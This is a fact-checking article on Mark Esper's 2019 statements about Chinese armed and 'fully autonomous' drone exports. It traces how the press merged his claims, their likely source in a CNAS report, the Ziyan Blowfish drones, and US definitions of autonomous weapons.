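# Mark Esper's 2019 claim about Chinese autonomous drone exports

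## What Esper said on 5 November 2019

On 5 November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US Secretary of Defense, said in a speech on artificial intelligence in Washington that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. He then said that Chinese weapons manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy". These were separate claims, and Esper never accused China of exporting autonomous killer drones to the Middle East, although many people remember him doing so. He also never mentioned the Blowfish A3, a small armed helicopter drone from the Chinese company Ziyan, which some of them associate with the accusation.

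Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019), published the same afternoon, combined the two claims in its headline. The claims need different evidence. Checking whether China exported drones to the Middle East means looking for deliveries, while a brochure is enough to show that a company advertised a drone as fully autonomous. Whether the drone could do what the company advertised is harder to check, and Esper did not vouch for it.

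### The conference and its purpose

Esper spoke at a conference held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan commission chartered by Congress. According to a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the commission released its interim report on 4 November and held the conference, its first, the next day. In the report, the commission called for faster public investment in AI research and noted worrying trends relative to China. At the conference, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer proposed spending $100 billion on emerging technologies, and Kent Walker of Google said the company was eager to work more closely with the Defense Department.

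According to the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Esper began with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he had served as a young infantry officer. He said that American smart bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS had made Soviet equipment obsolete in that war, and that rivals had been catching up since. His example was a July 2014 attack in eastern Ukraine, when Russian drones appeared over Ukrainian battalions, cyberattacks hit their communications, and artillery destroyed most of their armoured vehicles within minutes. He argued that AI would be the next technological leap and that the first country to make it would hold the advantage for many years.

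Esper said the United States needed private companies, and near the end of his remarks he told the audience, "we need your help". He acknowledged that some companies had doubts about military work, but said armies would use AI whatever American firms decided. The open question, he said, was whether authoritarian governments would "dominate AI, and by extension the battlefield".

Some readers at the time took this appeal to be the whole point of the speech. Crowell & Moring's *Secretary of Defense Esper Calls on Private Sector to Join Forces* (2019), a note the law firm sent its clients, does not mention drones, and neither does CSET's one-line summary. Esper spent two sentences of a recruiting speech on the drones, to show his audience what the competition was doing.

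### The two drone sentences

The sentences stand next to each other in the transcript. Set side by side, they have little in common beyond the word "drones".

| | Exports to the Middle East | Drones with "full autonomy" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Chinese government | Chinese weapons manufacturers |
| What they do | "already exporting" | "selling" |
| Destination | The Middle East, with no country specified | None |
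| The goods | "some of the most advanced military aerial drones" | Drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy" |
| Qualifier | None | "advertised" |

Esper began the sentence about autonomy with "In addition", which presents it as a separate point rather than a description of the drones he had just mentioned. "Selling" is also a weaker verb than "exporting". A company can be selling a product that nobody has bought, so the sentence could be true even if no such drone had ever left China. The phrase "the ability to conduct lethal targeted strikes" follows "including", which makes it part of what the sellers advertised. Esper also said, in the sentence about the Middle East, that Beijing was preparing to export stealth drones once they were ready, but he did not describe those as autonomous either.

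Esper seems to have used the qualifier "advertised" deliberately. *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics*, Breaking Defense's report that day, says he "clearly stressed" the word. Anyone who only read the text would miss that emphasis. The reporter inferred that Esper was at least somewhat sceptical of the makers.

Esper's framing made it easy for people to conflate the two statements. He began the passage by saying that AI was making autonomous vehicles better and cheaper, and that China's armed forces were "moving aggressively" to deploy them. He then mentioned unmanned submarines, the exports to the Middle East and the drones with "full autonomy", in that order. A listener could reasonably have heard all three as examples of autonomous vehicles. But Esper did not call the exported drones autonomous, and he gave no company, model or buyer for any of them. Neither Ziyan nor any Blowfish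 model appears in the transcript of the speech or the discussion after it.

### Submarines, surveillance and American ethics

Esper also said that Beijing was investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines to counter the US Navy. Autonomy is almost a necessity for such vessels because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, they can receive only low-bandwidth radio when submerged, which makes them very difficult to control from a distance. Esper then criticized China's domestic surveillance, citing the repression of more than a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region, and said that foreign companies were helping, knowingly or not, through their technology or research. He added that allies who bought Chinese 5G equipment would put shared intelligence at risk.

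His confidence varied from one charge to the next. On domestic surveillance he claimed "ample evidence". On autonomous drones he reported an advertisement.

He contrasted all this with the United States, "the world leader in military ethics", which he said would use AI lawfully and in keeping with its values. Five days earlier, on 31 October, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, had voted to recommend five principles for military AI: that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Katharina McFarland questioned Esper on the commission's behalf after the speech and asked about the board's report. Esper said he was very pleased with it.

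McFarland did not ask about the drones, but when she asked how AI would change the department's work, Esper gave his clearest account of what he thought a machine should and should not do. He described a tank whose AI scans the horizon and within milliseconds tells a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle, works out which enemy is the most immediate threat, and swings the gun round. Then, he said, "the man in the loop" decides whether to pull the trigger.

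When asked for final thoughts, Esper said he liked to tell NATO allies not to dismiss American warnings about China as "scaremongering". He said the United States had been "asleep at the switch" for some time and was only now waking up. He was defending the warnings about China in general, and said nothing more about drones.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Esper did not define "full autonomy", which is a seller's phrase. His department had defined autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on who picks the target, regardless of how the aircraft gets there.

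Suppose an army sends an armed drone to a road that enemy vehicles use. The drone is remotely operated if a pilot on the ground steers it, watches the video and fires the missile. If it takes off, follows a programmed route and lands by itself, a seller might well call it autonomous, but it is not an autonomous weapon while a person on the ground still chooses the vehicle and fires. It becomes one when the army can switch it on, send it to the road and leave it to find and attack vehicles that no person has picked out.

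A weapon can be highly automated and still fall between these cases. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. Esper's tank is semi-autonomous by this definition if the crew chooses the target and doesn't merely approve whatever the machine presents.

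For an advertised drone to fall outside this definition, an operator must select particular targets or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is choosing its own targets. If a drone can attack without further input, it is an autonomous weapon even when a person is watching and could call it off.

By this standard the phrase Esper quoted is ambiguous. "Full autonomy" might mean automatic take-off, navigation and landing. The mention of lethal strikes suggests an autonomous weapon, but a "targeted" strike could equally be one on a target that a person chose. The practical difference is large, because a drone that needs human approval to fire also needs a communications link that the enemy cannot jam, as Breaking Defense noted, while one that fires on its own does not. Breaking Defense also noted that a weapon that attacks anything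 warm and roughly human-sized is much easier to build than one that can tell a soldier from a civilian.

The directive also complicates the contrast with American ethics, because it is less strict than what Esper told the conference about the man in the loop. It does not require a man in the loop for every shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most proposed autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, including supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 the United States,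 like most major powers, also opposed a broad international ban on them, according to Breaking Defense.

When Esper spoke, the 2012 version of the directive was in force. The Department of Defense replaced it on 25 January 2023 but changed the definition only slightly. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two texts and found that the new one says "operator" where the old one said "human operator". The department now defines an operator as a person, so the same test applies to a drone on sale in 2019 and one on sale today.

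That may change, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. Proposals for the update differ. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for widening the definition to cover the software that connects sensors to weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest revision and observes that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

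### The restatement of September 2020

Esper repeated the claim about ten months later, in a video address to an online AI symposium organised by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Defense Department's AI office. Sources give slightly different dates. *Secretary of Defense, Dr. Mark T. Esper records statement* (Lynchard, 2020) is a photograph of him recording the address at the Pentagon on 8 September, and *Senior DOD officials' speeches at AI symposium and exposition* (Inside Defense, 2020) dates the address to 9 September. The department's news story, *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield* (Garamone, 2020), is dated 10 September and says he spoke "today", probably because the military website that carries it posted it a day late.

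Esper repeated much of his 2019 speech, including the passages on the Gulf War, Ukraine, the surveillance state and the contrast with American values. On weapons, he said that AI was there to support human decision-makers, "not replace them". But he changed the sentence on Chinese drones. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling "autonomous drones they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes". He no longer mentioned the Middle East or said that China was already exporting advanced drones. From that part of the 2019 speech, he kept only the stealth aircraft, which he still described as a future export.

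In 2019 Esper said that sellers advertised both the drones' autonomy and their ability to carry out strikes. In 2020 he himself called the drones "autonomous" and applied "they claim" only to the strikes. Taken literally, this is a stronger statement about autonomy than the one he had made to the commission. He cited no new evidence for it, and a speechwriter shortening the 2019 line would have produced much the same sentence.

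## Where the claim came from and how the press changed it

Esper named no source for either of his sentences about drones, but much of their wording matches a report that Gregory Allen, then a think-tank analyst, had published nine months earlier. Allen's only example of an autonomous drone was the Blowfish A2, and he took his description of its capabilities from Ziyan's website.

### From Ziyan's website to "full autonomy"

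In January 2019 Ziyan had an English page about the Blowfish A2, the A3's predecessor. Allen quoted a sentence from it in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published that February. Ziyan wrote that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", and gave the examples of "fixed-point timing detection, fixed-range reconnaissance, and targeted precision strikes".

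The clumsy English is probably a translation from Chinese, and it doesn't make clear whether the operator or the drone picks the target. "Fixed-point" and "fixed-range" sound like settings that an operator enters before take-off. If "targeted" is another such setting, the operator enters the target too, and the A2 would be semi-autonomous by the Defense Department's definition. But a buyer could take it to mean that the drone finds targets for itself. In *Ziyan UAV Blowfish A2 Attack Drone*, the gadget blog Mikeshouts paraphrased the same sales copy with the equally unclear phrase "targeted target strike".

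Allen had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, and he drew much of his report from conversations with officials, military researchers and company executives. For the Blowfish, he cited only the product page and a news agency story about sales. He used the drone to illustrate his own claim that Chinese manufacturers were already selling armed drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy", which is more than an advertisement can support. But he told readers that the sentence came from Ziyan's website and added that many current drones were "primarily remotely operated".

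Allen also connected autonomy with the Middle East before any reporter did. He wrote in a heading that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms", and he said that Ziyan had sold the A2 to the United Arab Emirates. So a version of the merged claim was in print by February 2019, though it was based on one small helicopter model and a press report of a sale.

Allen used the phrase "full autonomy" when he discussed the report with a journalist for The Verge. In *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019), he said that American drones could do simple things on autopilot, such as circling a target, while China was more aggressive about bringing autonomy close to the use of lethal force. His example was again the A2, which he said was advertised as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes".

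Ziyan does not seem to have used the words "full autonomy". They are not in the sentence Allen quoted, the Mikeshouts paraphrase, or two trade reports on the later A3. Ziyan may have used an equivalent phrase in a brochure or in Chinese, but the earliest known use of "full autonomy" for a Blowfish is Allen's, and he was summarising the advertisement in conversation.

The summary is stronger than Ziyan's original sentence, which leaves room for a person to decide when to fire. "Full autonomy" sounds as if it rules that person out, and it can mean that to a defence audience in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Emerging Military Technologies*, a background report for Congress, treats "full autonomy" as another name for weapons with the "human out of the loop".

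### What Esper's speech shares with Allen's report

Esper's passage on China follows Allen's report closely on at least six points.

| Subject | Allen's CNAS report, February 2019 | Esper, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone exports | "already is exporting many of its most advanced military aerial drones" | "already exporting some of the most advanced military aerial drones" |
| Stealth drones | "next generation stealth drones when those are available" | "next generation stealth UAVs when those come online" |
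| Drone makers | "already are selling armed drones with significant amounts of combat autonomy" | "are selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy" |
| Submarines | "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" | "low cost, long-range, autonomous and unmanned submarines" |
| Skipping a generation | AI as a chance for "leapfrog development" | China "believes it can leapfrog our current technology" |
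| Xi Jinping on AI | China must march "in the front ranks where it comes to theoretical research" | China must march "in the front ranks when it comes to theoretical research" |

The match on Xi is the weakest evidence. Both men were quoting an English translation that Elsa Kania and Rogier Creemers had published in November 2018, and any speechwriter could have found it. "Leapfrog" is also a common word in writing about Chinese technology. The match on the submarines is better evidence, because the same four descriptions appear in the same order, including the redundant pair "autonomous and unmanned".

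The drone passage is the most telling. Esper covered the same three subjects as Allen in the same order, first the exports, then the stealth drones, then the manufacturers. Just before his sentence on manufacturers, Allen also wrote that many current drones were mainly remote-controlled. Esper's speech has no equivalent sentence. Including one would have made listeners less likely to assume that the drones going to the Middle East were autonomous.

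Esper's wording on autonomy is closer to Vincent's Verge interview than to Allen's report. Both the Verge article and the speech use "advertised", "full autonomy" and "targeted strikes" in a single sentence. Esper added the word "lethal" and left out Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and the Blowfish. He was more careful than the report on one point, because he said the autonomy was advertised, whereas Allen had asserted it himself.

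No source confirms that Allen worked on the speech or that the speechwriters used his report, so the borrowing remains an inference from the wording. By November 2019 Allen was working for Esper's department, as chief of strategy and communications at the JAIC, and someone in that job might well help with a speech on AI or give the speechwriters an old report. Esper may also have had intelligence that he could not quote. But if the inference is right, his sentence on autonomy could have been written from just a product page and an analyst's summary of it.

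### Defense One and the Blowfish A3

The best-known account of the speech, Defense One's *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast*, appeared the same day. Its reporter, Patrick Tucker, opened by writing that China was exporting drones "that it advertises as having lethal autonomy" to the Middle East. His wording combined Esper's two sentences and made China both the exporter and the advertiser.

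Tucker then wrote that no senior defense official had previously "acknowledged" that China was selling drones able to kill with little or no human oversight. No earlier statement of that kind by a senior official is known, and Allen was not in government when he wrote his report. But "acknowledged" implies that the claim was true, and Esper had said only that sellers advertised such drones. Tucker printed both of Esper's sentences in full immediately afterwards, so readers could compare them with the headline.

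In the next paragraph, Tucker introduced the Blowfish A3 with "for instance", as his own example of the kind of drone Esper meant, and described it as a helicopter drone with a machine gun. He then quoted Ziyan on what it could do, using exactly the same words that Allen had taken from the page for the A2.

It is unclear whether Ziyan ever used that sentence for the A3. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019*, a trade report on the A3's appearance at a Russian air show, describes a 38 kg electric helicopter that can carry 15 kg of weapons, such as small rockets, a machine gun, or eight tubes for dropping shells from at least 300 metres. The report mentions flying in swarms but not autonomous strikes.

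Army Recognition, another trade outlet, described more of the A3's automation. The drones hold formation by communicating with one another, even after losing the signal from the ground, and they can take off from and land on a moving vehicle. The feature closest to an autonomous weapon is a system that detects, identifies and tracks moving targets, but Army Recognition did not report that the A3 can fire without a human decision.

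Ziyan may have reused its old text for the new A3, as companies often do, and Tucker could have read it on a page for that model. But he cited Allen's report in the next paragraph, so he may equally have taken the sentence from there and applied it to the wrong drone. The error would be small, since the two models are similar, but it would explain why people who remember the speech tend to remember the A3, while Allen wrote only about the A2.

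Tucker cited Allen's report to support Esper's claim. If Esper's speechwriters had drawn on that report, the support was circular. Tucker told readers that Allen worked at the JAIC, but he did not mention how closely the speech matched the report.

Two smaller changes made the story sound more urgent. Tucker wrote that Ziyan "is negotiating" to sell the A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Allen's February 2019 report had dated those talks to November 2019, almost certainly a typo for 2018, since his source was a story from November 2018. The error made year-old talks look current on the day of Esper's speech. Tucker also quoted Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms company Norinco, as forecasting battlefields without people "as early as 2025". In Allen's account, Zeng gave no date for that forecast, but expected lethal autonomous weapons to be common by 2025.

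Tucker left out Allen's statement that Ziyan had already sold the A2 to the Emirates, the one detail that might have supported his headline. The only Middle Eastern buyer Tucker named for a Blowfish was Saudi Arabia, which he said was still negotiating.

### Other coverage of the speech

Some outlets did not lead with the drone claim. The Association of Defense Communities' *Stronger Talent Needed in AI Race, Esper Says* (2019) reported Esper's complaint that the department managed talent with "an industrial age system" and did not mention drones. The Washington Examiner's *Election security, Artificial Intelligence among future threats on Pentagon's radar* (2019) opened with his appeal to industry.

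Fox News, the aviation site FlightGlobal and the technology site Futurism were among the outlets that did report on the drones. The table compares their opening lines with those of the defence press and with Esper's sentence on autonomy.

| | Who is selling | Middle East | Sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esper | Chinese weapons manufacturers | No | "advertised" |
| Breaking Defense | Chinese companies | No | "they claim" |
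| Inside Defense | The Chinese government | In the headline only | "advertised", but not in the headline |
| Defense One | China | Yes | "advertises", but not in the headline |
| Fox News | China | Yes | "allegedly" |
| FlightGlobal | China | Yes | None |
| Futurism | Chinese military contractors | Yes | None |

Reporters probably merged Esper's claims because of how he arranged the passage and because they had to fit a complicated statement into one line. Mishearing does not explain it, since the Inside Defense reporter had the text of Esper's prepared remarks and quoted from it, but still described the Chinese government as the exporter of drones with "full autonomy".

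Breaking Defense stayed closest to what Esper said. Its reporter, like Esper, described the companies as the sellers, left the Middle East out of the opening, and was the only one of these writers to mention the stress on "advertised". But in the line under the headline, Breaking Defense wrote without qualification that China was using AI to "develop and export autonomous weapons".

Fox News merged Esper's two sentences in an unusual way. It opened its article by reporting that China was exporting drones to the Middle East that could "allegedly" carry out lethal targeted strikes, and did not mention autonomy there. Taken literally, that is not much of an accusation, because any armed drone with a remote pilot can do the same. The article quotes both of Esper's sentences in full further down.

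FlightGlobal's article is harder to reconcile with the speech. It begins by stating without caveat that China is exporting drones to the Middle East "capable of launching autonomous attacks", citing Esper. The reporter waits until near the end to say that it is "not clear what UAV Esper is talking about", and suggests the Blowfish A2, whose manufacturer "claims" that it can perform autonomous strikes. The article also misquotes Esper, changing "capable of full autonomy" to "capable for autonomy".

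FlightGlobal also credited Esper with arguments he did not make in the speech. According to the article, he warned that the spread of Chinese drones was dangerous because China had no military ethics guidelines to restrict autonomy, and that autocratic governments could buy the technology and use it against their own people. The reporter seems to have combined Esper's remarks on American ethics, Chinese surveillance and drones into an argument about exports.

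Futurism went further than the other outlets, reporting that Chinese contractors had "already started to sell" autonomous killer robots to customers in the Middle East and that the era of killer robots had arrived. The article credited Defense One as its source and gave the A3 as the example. It then described the Chinese government as "already entrenched in the killer robot trade" and offered Esper's sentence about ordinary drone exports as proof. The writer added only near the end that China may have won the race "if Ziyan is telling the truth".

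Asia Times reprinted most of the Defense One article almost word for word, including the mention of the A3 and Zeng's misdated forecast, under a picture of the drone credited to Futurism. It also copied several paragraphs from Breaking Defense, including Esper's plea not to dismiss American warnings as scaremongering, but left out the observation about the word "advertised".

In the official transcript, Esper spoke of "some of the most advanced" military drones, and Breaking Defense, Inside Defense, Fox News and FlightGlobal all quoted him that way. Defense One misquoted the phrase as "some of its most advanced", and the same error appears in Futurism and Asia Times. The shared error shows that the drone passage in all three articles has a single origin, so together they amount to one report of that part of the speech.

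### How the merged version entered research

Elsa Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), a Brookings Institution paper, included the merged claim five months after the speech. Kania, who had co-translated the Xi speech that Allen and Esper both quoted, wrote that Esper had warned of Chinese manufacturers selling drones "to the Middle East" that they advertised as capable of full autonomy. She kept the manufacturers and the word "advertised", which many reporters had dropped, but she took the destination from a different sentence in Esper's speech. The word "lethal" is also missing from inside her quotation. Her footnote cites the Defense One article rather than the transcript.

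Kania noted that Esper had not specified a weapon, and inferred that he "may have had in mind" one of Ziyan's. Her sources on the drone were Air Recognition's report on the A3 and a 2017 article from a Chinese military website, and she cautioned that nothing beyond Ziyan's marketing confirmed its capabilities.

The Congressional Research Service later attributed that inference to Esper himself. In the February 2024 version of *Emerging Military Technologies*, it told Congress that, according to Esper, manufacturers "such as Ziyan" had advertised weapons able to "select and engage targets autonomously". The phrase "select and engage" comes from the Pentagon's directive and appears in neither Esper's speech nor Ziyan's page. Using it turned Ziyan's ambiguous marketing into a claim to meet the official American definition of an autonomous weapon. The footnote again cites Defense One.

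In other respects the congressional researchers were more careful than the press. They did not mention the Middle East, they kept the point that sellers advertised the autonomy, and they added that it was "unclear whether these claims are accurate". Theirs is the latest known repetition, and none from 2025 or 2026 has been found so far.

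## Whether the evidence supports the claim

The evidence supports most of what Esper said about Chinese drones. China was selling armed drones to the Middle East in large numbers, a Chinese state company was looking for foreign buyers for a stealth drone, and at least one manufacturer was advertising that its drones would carry out strikes "autonomously". The headlines claimed more than Esper did. Nobody has published good evidence that Chinese drones able to choose and attack their own targets had reached the Middle East by 2019, or that any have since.

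### Armed drone exports to the Middle East

The evidence that China was exporting armed drones to the Middle East is strong. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a database of arms transfers, found that China exported 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18. Five of those 13 countries were in the Middle East (Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), according to The National Interest, which quoted SIPRI. The South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries* noted that the United States sold only five armed drones in the ten years from 2009, all to Britain.

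Most of the Chinese drones belonged to two families, the Wing Loong and the CH-4, which people often compare to the American Reaper. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China makes the Wing Loong, and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes the CH-4. Both companies are state-owned, so Esper had good reason to name the Chinese government as the exporter.

The table compares a 2018 count of armed drones with other figures. The 2018 count comes from *Armed Drones in the Middle East*, a database by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Most of the other figures come from *Chinese Defense Exports to the Middle East* (Segev, 2026), a study for an Israeli think tank that draws on SIPRI data, and *Uninhabited Middle East*, a 2026 survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

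| Buyer | RUSI, 2018 | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | At least 5 Wing Loong and 5 Wing Loong II | 25 Wing Loong I in 2013–17, and 15 Wing Loong II (Segev) |
| Saudi Arabia | An initial 5 Wing Loong II and 2 CH-4 | 50 Wing Loong II in 2017–22 (Segev); at least 12 CH-4 (IISS) |
| Iraq | 4 CH-4B | 10 CH-4 in 2019 (a US inspector general) |
| Jordan | 2 CH-4B | None |
| Egypt | None | CH-4B and Wing Loong I, number not given (Segev) |

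The counts differ partly because RUSI recorded minimum and initial numbers, while Segev's Saudi total includes drones that arrived after Esper's speech. Even by RUSI's count, four countries in the region had at least 23 Chinese armed drones the year before he spoke.

Some buyers had already used Chinese drones in combat. *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), an Agence France-Presse article from China's biggest air show, cited Chinese media reports that Iraq's military had carried out at least 260 CH-4 strikes against the Islamic State group by late 2018. It also mentioned reports that the Emirates had used a Chinese-made drone to target a rebel leader in Yemen.

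American export policy helped China win these customers. Several Gulf states first tried to buy armed drones from the United States, which held back because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries that limits exports of missiles and large drones. Iraq and the Emirates both turned to China after failing to complete deals for American Predators, according to South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. The Trump administration loosened the rules in April 2018, citing Chinese competition. China also attracted buyers by charging less and setting fewer political conditions, according to CBS News' *China drives use of armed drones in Middle East, report finds*.

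Esper's phrase "some of the most advanced" is more open to argument. It is fair if he meant advanced by Chinese standards, since China's air force flies the Wing Loong I and II as the GJ-1 and GJ-2. The exported drones were less impressive in use. In 2019 the US inspector general found that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's ten CH-4s able to fly missions, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026).

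China's position in this market has since weakened. According to IISS, Gulf buyers were dissatisfied with their early Chinese drones and did not want to depend on one supplier, so they bought Turkish and South African models and began to develop their own. Some of the older Chinese drones seem to have ended up in the wars in Libya and Sudan. The United States has also become more willing to sell. In May 2025 it agreed to supply Qatar with eight MQ-9B drones for almost $2 billion, and it has been negotiating a much larger sale to Saudi Arabia.

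The war with Iran may reverse some of this. Al-Monitor reported in June 2026 that Iranian attacks had made Gulf states more interested in weapons they could buy quickly and cheaply, which favours China. The largest reported deal is a $5 billion plan to build about 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year in Jeddah, but neither government has confirmed it. An earlier Saudi plan is a reason for caution. In 2017 a Saudi research centre and CASC agreed to set up a drone factory. Kania wrote in 2020 that CASC had opened a CH-4 plant in the country, but IISS concluded that the factory "seemingly never materialised".

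### Stealth drones

When Esper said that Beijing was preparing to export stealth drones, China had already shown one to foreign buyers. CASC unveiled the CH-7 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018. It is a flying wing with a 22-metre wingspan, and Ehret reported that it could fly at more than 800 km/h and reach 13,000 metres. Its chief engineer, Shi Wen, said he was convinced that "clients will quickly contact us". CASC planned the first flight for late 2019, so the aircraft was probably still untested when Esper spoke.

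Esper's statement was accurate as a description of what China intended. Allen had gone slightly further in his February 2019 report, writing that China's government had said it would export such drones.

There is no sign that China has delivered any CH-7s to the Middle East. The CH-7 does not appear in the IISS list of Gulf drone purchases from 2010 to 2025, and Segev's country-by-country review, which runs to March 2026, does not mention a sale. Neither source is complete, since IISS lists only selected purchases and Segev assumes that SIPRI misses some deals. But the purchase of a stealth drone with a 22-metre wingspan would be hard to keep secret for long. The reported Jeddah deal is for the Wing Loong-3, which is not a stealth aircraft.

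### Advertisements for autonomous strikes

Esper was also right that Chinese companies advertised autonomy in armed drones, although "full autonomy" went further than the known advertising from the time. Besides the line on its website about "targeted precision strikes", Ziyan issued a statement in 2019 about software that lets up to ten of its helicopters attack together. UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* reprinted the details alongside Defense One's account of Esper's speech.

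According to this statement, an operator presses one button and the drones take off, avoid one another and fly to "their designated target". Once ordered to attack, they "engage the target autonomously in a coordinated manner". This is closer to Esper's wording than the website was, because it applies "autonomously" directly to an attack. In this account, though, someone still designates the target and gives the order.

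Esper spoke of "manufacturers" in the plural, but Ziyan is the only one that reporters and researchers have connected with his remark. There may well have been others. Kania wrote that a growing number of new Chinese firms were advertising and exporting weapons "said to possess some level of autonomy".

### Whether the Blowfish reached the Middle East

The headlines are true only if a Chinese drone that reached the Middle East could choose and attack targets by itself. The Wing Loong and CH-4 meet only the first condition, having reached the region. SIPRI describes the armed drones in its export count as "remotely controlled", and the autonomy that their makers advertise concerns flying. The designer of the GJ-1, for example, called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself when something unexpected happened. The Blowfish is the only remaining candidate.

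Ziyan probably sold some drones in the region, but nearly all the evidence comes from Ziyan. At the 2018 Zhuhai show, Ehret spoke to Wu Xiaozhen, the company's overseas project director, who was handing out brochures for the Blowfish A2. "We can add an AK-47 or a machine gun," she told him. Ehret reported that Abu Dhabi was "already a customer" and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks. He named no source but almost certainly heard this at Ziyan's stand. Allen's account of the A2's sales appears to rest on this article.

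In April 2019 the company gave a slightly different account to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A representative quoted in *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019) said that Ziyan's combat-ready helicopters were operating in four countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa. The representative did not name the countries or say which had the Blowfish.

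The most specific evidence dates from the Moscow air show, about two months before Esper's speech. Genty-Boudry's *MAKS 2019: Ziyan's UAV Blowfish A3*, a short article for the trade magazine Air & Cosmos, cited a Ziyan spokesperson as saying that the military version of the A3 "should be starting its deployment" with Emirati forces. Air Recognition printed much the same text but left out the spokesperson, so the deployment reads as an established fact. Both articles were probably passing on one remark by the seller, so they probably don't independently confirm the deployment.

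No buyer appears to have confirmed a delivery, and there is no known report of a Blowfish in combat. The Blowfish is also missing from the IISS list of Gulf purchases. That list includes several light drones, one of them a Chinese model that the Emirates bought in about 2023, so size alone does not explain the omission. Still, a government could buy a handful of 38 kg helicopters without outsiders noticing, which is much less likely with a fleet of Wing Loongs.

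Ziyan is still pursuing the Middle Eastern market. At an Abu Dhabi exhibition in early 2026, it announced a ten-year partnership with AxisNova Technology, an Emirati firm that will handle technical support, after-sales service and regional operations for the Blowfish series. *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) reported that the company wanted to support its drones locally rather than only sell them. A firm has more reason to sign such an agreement if it already has customers in the region, so the partnership makes earlier sales somewhat more likely. But the announcement named no customers, gave no numbers and did not mention weapons.

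### What the Blowfish can do

The published specifications describe a small, short-range aircraft, and they do not agree with one another.

| | A2 (Global Times) | A3 (Air Recognition) | A3 (Army Recognition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 38 kg at take-off | 38 kg | 12 kg |
| Payload | 12 kg | 15 kg of weapons | Not given |
| Endurance | Not given | 90 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| Top speed | 130 km/h | Not given | 100 km/h |

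A 12 kg helicopter could hardly lift 15 kg of weapons, so at least one of the figures for the A3 must be wrong or refer to a different version. Army Recognition may have printed a payload as the weight, since the A2 carries 12 kg. Army Recognition also says the A3's video and control link has a range of 30 km. Within that distance an operator can watch the video and choose the target, so the drone could carry out the strikes in Ziyan's advertising without choosing its own targets.

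The swarm software is not conclusive evidence either, because holding formation and avoiding collisions are flying skills. The A3's ability to track moving targets is also inconclusive, because a semi-autonomous weapon may have it too.

The advertising does little to settle whether the claim is true. For example, a crew with one Blowfish A3 might see three enemy trucks parked in a yard. The operator marks the middle truck on the video and orders an attack. The drone then flies to the truck, follows it if it drives off, and drops its shells without further help.

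In a variant of this attack, the operator marks the yard on a map and tells the drone to attack any trucks there. The software finds the three trucks, picks the middle one and attacks it. The drone is an autonomous weapon only in this second case, because its software picks the truck. Ziyan could still call either attack an autonomous "precision strike", and the truck's driver would notice no difference.

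The ten-drone swarm could also be semi-autonomous. If the operator selects all three trucks and the drones divide the trucks among themselves, they are attacking "in a coordinated manner", as Ziyan promised, but a person still chose that group of targets. The Congressional Research Service also classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers them after launch.

Kania pointed out that outsiders cannot readily judge from a drone's appearance how far it relies on remote control. Ziyan sent Global Times a video of a Blowfish A2 dropping four bombs that exploded just above their target. The video is evidence that the A2 can bomb a target, but it does not show whether a person or the drone chose it. Finding out would require the software, the operator's manual or a test with the control link switched off, and nobody has published any of these.

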